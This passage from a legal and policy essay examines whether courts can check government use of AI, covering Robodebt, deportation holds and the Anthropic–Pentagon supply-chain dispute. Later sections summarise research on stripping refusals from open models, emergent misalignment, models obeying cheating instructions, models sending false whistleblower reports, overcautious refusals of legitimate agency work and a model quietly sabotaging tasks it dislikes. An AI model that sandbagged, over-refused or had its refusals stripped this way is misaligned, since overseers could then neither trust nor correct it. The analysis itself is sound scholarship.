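If the unlawful decisions have the same cause, a court could stop all 2,000 a day by ordering the government to correct the system. A class action that took 2,000 judge-hours would use less time than one day of individual challenges in the 50 percent scenario.

Courts may find it easier to treat people as a class when software makes the decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked for Walmart, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. The women couldn't point to one policy that explained every decision. If one model rejected many people under the same instructions, they could cite those instructions as the shared policy, provided they could get them.

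The argument that relief is indivisible is less promising. The government can easily give a program a list of plaintiffs to treat differently, so it could tell a judge that a narrower order was feasible. A court could avoid this problem by setting the policy aside, but the challengers would have to show that a model's instructions, or an update to the model, counted as an agency action that a court can review. Caputo's proposal to treat large model changes as policy changes would help them.

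The system must also be built so that it can be corrected. If the fault is a written rule, such as Robodebt's division by 26, a programmer can remove it in minutes. If a model learned the fault from past decisions, engineers may have to retrain it, and the new version could make different mistakes. The agency also needs a way to keep working in the meantime. A judge will hesitate to switch off a system that pays two million people if the agency has dismissed the staff who used to pay them. It would be much easier for the judge to act if the agency kept the last lawful version ready to run.

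Someone then has to check that the correction worked. Suppose a court-appointed expert runs 3,000 randomly chosen cases through the corrected system, a test courts have never been able to run on thousands of human officials. At the old error rate of 2 percent, about 60 of the decisions would be unlawful. If the expert finds none, the true rate is very probably below 0.1 percent.

Correcting past decisions takes longer than stopping new ones. Australia needed only one announcement to stop relying on income averaging, but it took another six months to announce refunds on about 470,000 debts. It could offer those refunds only because its records showed which debts depended on averaging.

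A single order also carries risks. If the judge is wrong, the mistake affects everyone at once, and if a higher court suspends the order, everyone loses its protection. An executive could also replace the policy instead of correcting it. Courts blocked Trump's first travel ban within days in 2017, but he issued a second version and then a third, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. Those revisions took months. An executive using AI to draft and apply the policy might produce a new version in an afternoon, but the people challenging it would still need a hearing.

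### When correction comes too late

Even a perfect correction can't undo all the harm. Robodebt's victims got refunds, but the royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Deportation is the hardest case for courts because it can put a person beyond their reach within hours. Astudillo found that the government had deported some detainees before a judge could rule on their petitions. In 2009 the Supreme Court reasoned that deportation isn't automatically irreparable, partly because the government had told it that people who later won their cases could come back. Three years later the government admitted that it had no consistent practice of bringing them back. On March 15, 2025, the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. He returned on June 6, almost two months after the Supreme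 Court told the government to facilitate his return, and his case had drawn worldwide attention that few others get.

Courts can act quickly enough if they learn of a case in time. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, 2025, the Supreme Court barred the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans held in Texas, although no court had yet certified them as a class. The detainees had received roughly 24 hours' notice, which the Court later held was too little. But lawyers had learned that the government was about to act. If an AI system chose the passengers, booked the plane and prepared the papers within an hour, lawyers might not find out in time to go to court.

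Automatically pausing government action would help more than having judges rule faster. In May 2025 the federal court in Maryland barred the government from deporting detained immigrants for about two working days after they filed habeas petitions there. The Justice Department sued every judge on the court over the order, and a visiting judge dismissed the suit in August.

Maryland's rule protects only people who manage to file. Software could apply a two-day hold to every deportation and notify the detainee's lawyer when the hold began. If the government deported 1,000 people a day, the hold would keep about 2,000 more people in detention at any time, burdening both them and the government. It would cost much less than giving everyone an individual hearing, but Congress would probably have to require it, because an executive that wanted to act before the courts could stop it would have no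 reason to adopt the hold.

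## Whose orders government AI follows in practice

The US government buys its most advanced AI from a few companies, which decide how a model behaves before any official gives it an instruction. A president who wanted AI to help evade a court order would therefore need a model whose maker allowed that use, or one that the government could modify.

### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share Davidson and colleagues' worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as some of those people would have. It asks Claude to consider how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether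 the person is acting openly.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude "should refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power" illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic makes this refusal absolute only for attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. It leaves smaller matters to Claude's judgment, probably including a minister's plan to delay complying with one injunction.

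OpenAI puts more weight on forbidden uses. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* commits the company not to let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also tells the models not to break the law. But OpenAI doesn't want them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says this would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

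These rules apply only partly to the AI systems governments buy. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers to the general public, and says some specialized models don't fully fit it. A spokesperson told *Time* in January 2026 that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same document. OpenAI applies its list of forbidden uses to every deployment, but its promise never to use hidden instructions to make answers less objective covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT.

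Citizens also can't enforce either document, and each company can rewrite its own. For this reason, Lawfare objects to Anthropic calling its document a "constitution", arguing that a real one limits rulers to protect the people they rule, while Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read.

### What a supplier can control after delivery

Since March 2025, US defence and intelligence agencies have used a version of Claude called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how it differs from the commercial version, which has three layers of protection: its training, software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and a usage policy that customers accept. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy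 is also looser, and allows offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The policy for Claude Gov has always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these bans are purely contractual. Anthropic can't read the government's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. If an official used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it. After delivery, only the model's training could make it refuse.

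Lin's account includes only one set of refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. The refusals had nothing to do with illegal orders. They mistakenly blocked a public health agency, and mistakes like that would make officials ask for an override.

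### The dispute over two limits

In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

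Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors would never have a veto over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe products out of sensitive systems, if it didn't accept the new term by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

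Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and a State Department message gave "per POTUS" as the reason for cutting ties. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. A president evidently has little trouble controlling which software civilian agencies use.

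Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

| | Judge Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defence procurement law from 2010 | Supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
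| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin had already blocked the government's measures in March. In August she found that the case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its author, Emil Michael, was also the department's negotiator. He told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but dropped that claim a week later. The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here." Lin treated the stated reason as a pretext, citing the Supreme Court's ruling on the census citizenship question.

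She also made clear that the department could stop buying from Anthropic whenever it liked. It broke the law by punishing the company.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions," but held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. He reasoned that even if Anthropic couldn't change a model after delivering it, the company would train the next version, and the department couldn't use a model that stayed "trapped in amber." Katsas also accepted Hegseth's fear that heavily restricted models might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

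Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

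Neither case is finished. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

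The dispute is weaker evidence about illegal orders than it might seem, because the department asked only for lawful uses and Anthropic was refusing some uses that may well be lawful. Under the contract term the department wanted, surveillance that a judge had forbidden would still be a breach. But the executive's own lawyers would initially decide what was lawful, and the supplier couldn't see what the model was doing.

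The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a problem for law-following AI. A supplier that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would also be designing a product that sometimes didn't work. On the majority's reading, the supplier's good motive would not protect it if the defence secretary concluded that such refusals endangered operations. Congress could remove this risk by making the refusals mandatory.

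### Is a company's veto any better than an official's?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military decisions, which he said belong to the president and the public, not to "unelected tech executives." The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* likewise argues, in calmer terms, that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the voters, and that a vendor that can withhold important technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it means no harm.

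This objection is serious, and the comparison with officials mostly supports it. An official who refuses an order has sworn an oath to the Constitution, can be called as a witness and leaves behind colleagues who know the case. A company's executives owe their main legal duties to the company. They also set limits on how their AI can be used in advance, for thousands of situations they will never hear about. If Anthropic had banned the use of Claude for something most voters wanted, such as checking tax returns, those voters' only recourse would have been to support a government that bought from another company.

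But the government can buy from another company, so "veto" is a strong word. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. An official in the chain of command can stop a decision, at least until someone replaces that official, whereas Anthropic could only decline to sell on the terms offered. Anthropic had also stated its own terms openly. Hegseth's description would much better fit a company that secretly trained a model to sabotage certain orders.

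An AI company's limits on government use would amount to a veto if no other company could match its model, or if every supplier adopted the same limits. A few company executives could then decide what an elected government may do. Amodei and the administration would probably agree that Congress should write the rules for something like mass surveillance, but they disagree about who should decide until it does.

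The bigger weakness for courts is that suppliers are easy to pressure. Anthropic gave evidence that reinstating the measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It held out anyway, but it had a strong commercial business and a public reputation for caution. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A leader who needs only one willing supplier can therefore punish the first to refuse as a warning to the others.

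Rozenshtein filed a brief on Anthropic's side in March 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* now lists him as a member of the company's technical staff. These ties are relevant to assessing his work on AI and the presidency, although he published his main argument before the dispute.

### Contract terms and models without a supplier

The administration has also tried to settle the question through standard contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which buys software for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose and would prohibit refusals based on the supplier's own policies. A critic at Lawfare called the draft "governance by sledgehammer" but agreed that it addressed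 a real problem.

Such a clause would arguably still permit refusals based on law, since obeying the law isn't a company policy. But the agency would probably reply that its lawyers had approved the order and that the supplier was imposing its own legal opinion. To protect courts, a clause would need to name the refusals a supplier may build in, starting with refusals to take actions that a binding court order forbids.

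Memoranda from the White House budget office limit how agencies use AI, but also carry out the president's demands about the models themselves. The April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them, ensure that people can intervene, and let those affected appeal. It doesn't cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive its requirements. A December 2025 memorandum, which follows Trump's order against "woke AI," tells agencies to require truthful and ideologically neutral language models. Agencies will judge neutrality themselves. A president can rewrite either memorandum without asking Congress, so they restrain officials better than they restrain the president.

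A government that no longer wants to rely on suppliers can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Meta gave US defence agencies permission to use its Llama models in November 2024. The maker can still set licence terms, but it can't see how a ministry uses the model or switch it off.

Removing the refusals from such a model takes little skill. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests, and found that refusal in each model depended largely on one pattern. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests and lost very little of their other abilities. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a government that relied on them would give up some capability.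 That loss would matter for outplanning opponents, but much less for sorting asylum claims or screening staff emails.

Retraining a model to break rules can also have side effects that a leader wouldn't want. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on a set the researchers had selected. The effect disappeared when the training examples said the flawed code was for a security class. A ministry that trained an AI system on examples of evading judges might get one that deceived the ministry too. But it might similarly avoid this by including a legal memo in each example that called the evasion lawful, so the side effect isn't a reliable protection for courts.

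### How models respond to dishonest orders

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, describes a large experiment that compared how people and AI models respond to improper instructions. In a game where people earned more by reporting higher die rolls, one person gave the instructions and another person or an AI model did the reporting. When told to cheat as much as possible, most human agents didn't fully comply, but the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, usually did. A second task about evading taxes gave a similar result. Of the safeguards the researchers tried, forbidding the specific kind of cheating in the user's own instructions worked best, and general appeals to honesty worked less well.

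This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' expectation that software will obey more readily than officials do. It would also worsen the outlook for courts in the earlier comparison of twenty officials with twenty copies, which assumed that people and models were equally likely to refuse. But lying about a die roll is very different from ignoring an injunction. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones more heavily on how to handle improper requests. The safeguard that worked best, an explicit ban in the instructions, is of little use here because a leader who wants an illegal act won't include one.

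A fair test for government use would put a model in an agency, give it realistic files and tools, and order it to do something a judge had just forbidden. The test would then change one thing at a time, such as adding a memo from the president's lawyers or having a junior official make the request instead of the minister. It would also need to include matching lawful orders, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. If a model obeyed the illegal order 10 percent of the time without the memo and 80 percent with it, a court would know that the model's training offered almost no protection against a determined executive.

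Some models go beyond refusing and report what they find. Anthropic researchers released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025 and used it on 14 models in 111 simulated situations. In some of these, a model working inside an organization came across evidence of wrongdoing and could report it to outsiders. Some models did, but they occasionally tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. An AI system with this tendency would send judges and legislators many false reports, and they might start to ignore the true ones.

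If its training had given it something like ethical doubts about a task, a model might also resist by deliberately doing the work badly without saying so.

An AI workforce that quietly spoiled illegal projects would look a little like an official who drags their feet, because the person in charge couldn't easily tell reluctance from difficulty. The judges Parrillo studied had the same trouble with agencies. A leader who suspected that the AI might do this could not be sure of any plan that depended on it.

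Such a model, though, would be more like an unreliable tool than a protection for courts. Colonel Cho knew what he was preventing when he told reinforcements in South Korea to wait, and he later explained it under oath. Nobody could question a model under oath about why its work had got worse. It might also do a judge's task badly, for example if it rated a detainee's claim to release as doubtful. An open refusal would be better for everyone, because a judge could read it and a minister could challenge it.

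An executive can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In May 2025 someone at xAI made an unauthorized change to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. One employee altered the answers that millions of people got, and the public noticed within hours because the answers were so odd. Far fewer people would see the effects of a similar change inside a government system, and most of them would work for the executive.

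### Can leaders become captives of their briefings?

A leader might also lose control of AI that never refuses an order. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu argues that rulers who can't check the information they receive end up approving decisions that others have in effect made. They keep the formal right to decide, but power moves to whoever handles the information. Niu takes the idea from imperial China and pairs three historical examples with parts of modern AI systems.

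| Chinese example | Source of power | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao called a deer a horse and punished officials who disagreed | Making the truth costly to tell | Training on human ratings, which can reward agreement over accuracy |
| Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which he saw first | Choosing what the ruler reads | Search software that picks which files a model or official sees |
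| Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it | Writing the default answer | Memos and decisions that a model drafts |

The Ming example is the most convincing. Approving a fluent draft takes seconds, while rejecting it means going back to the files and starting again, so a busy leader will usually approve. Niu points to a New York lawyer who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. But the other side's lawyers exposed that mistake when they looked for the cases and couldn't find them. A draft is dangerous mainly when nobody has a reason to check it, which happens more often in a ministry than in a courtroom.

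The Qin comparison is weaker. Zhao Gao made officials agree with him against the emperor, whereas a flattering model agrees with its user. A president whose AI praises every plan may make terrible decisions, but the president is still the one making them. Such a president might badly underestimate how much voters would resent defying a court, and so defy one when the political view would predict compliance.

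Niu's chancellors and eunuchs also had ambitions, whereas a search system that leaves out a report usually does so because someone built it that way or because of an error. If power moves away from leaders, most of it probably goes to the aides who choose the system's sources and write its instructions, or to the company that trained it. Leaders have always depended on aides like these, and AI would let fewer of them control more of what a leader reads.

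Niu also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters. A risk-scoring system flagged applicants partly by nationality, and Niu says it blinded the state to its citizens' innocence. The system influenced whom officials investigated, but officials, legislators and judges caused much of the harm. The law demanded harsh repayments for small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until 2019.

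Leaders can escape the trap with modest effort. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions a day and 1 percent of the drafts distort the facts. An independent team that reworks 20 random cases a day from the original files has about an 18 percent chance of picking at least one distorted draft each day, and about a 98 percent chance over 20 working days. The team must be able to recognize the distortion and have access to files that the AI didn't select. Niu recommends deliberate checks of this kind. They become harder as agencies dismiss people who can do the work by hand.

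Niu's statistics can't settle how far leaders already depend on AI, because they cover failures that became public and don't measure what leaders read. The Anthropic dispute provides a little evidence. Several civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, so they can't have depended on it much. The Defense Department gave itself up to six months to do the same, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after calling the company an unacceptable threat. That suggests the department did depend on Claude somewhat, though it expected to replace it.

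Courts could find it harder to hold a leader responsible once that leader has become dependent on AI. Criminal contempt generally requires that someone knowingly disobeyed a clear order. If an AI system left a judge's order out of a minister's morning summary and drafted the instruction that violated it, the minister could truthfully swear to not having known about the order. The clerk who approved the draft might know little more. The judge would then have to find out who decided what went into the summary, and that person might work for a supplier.
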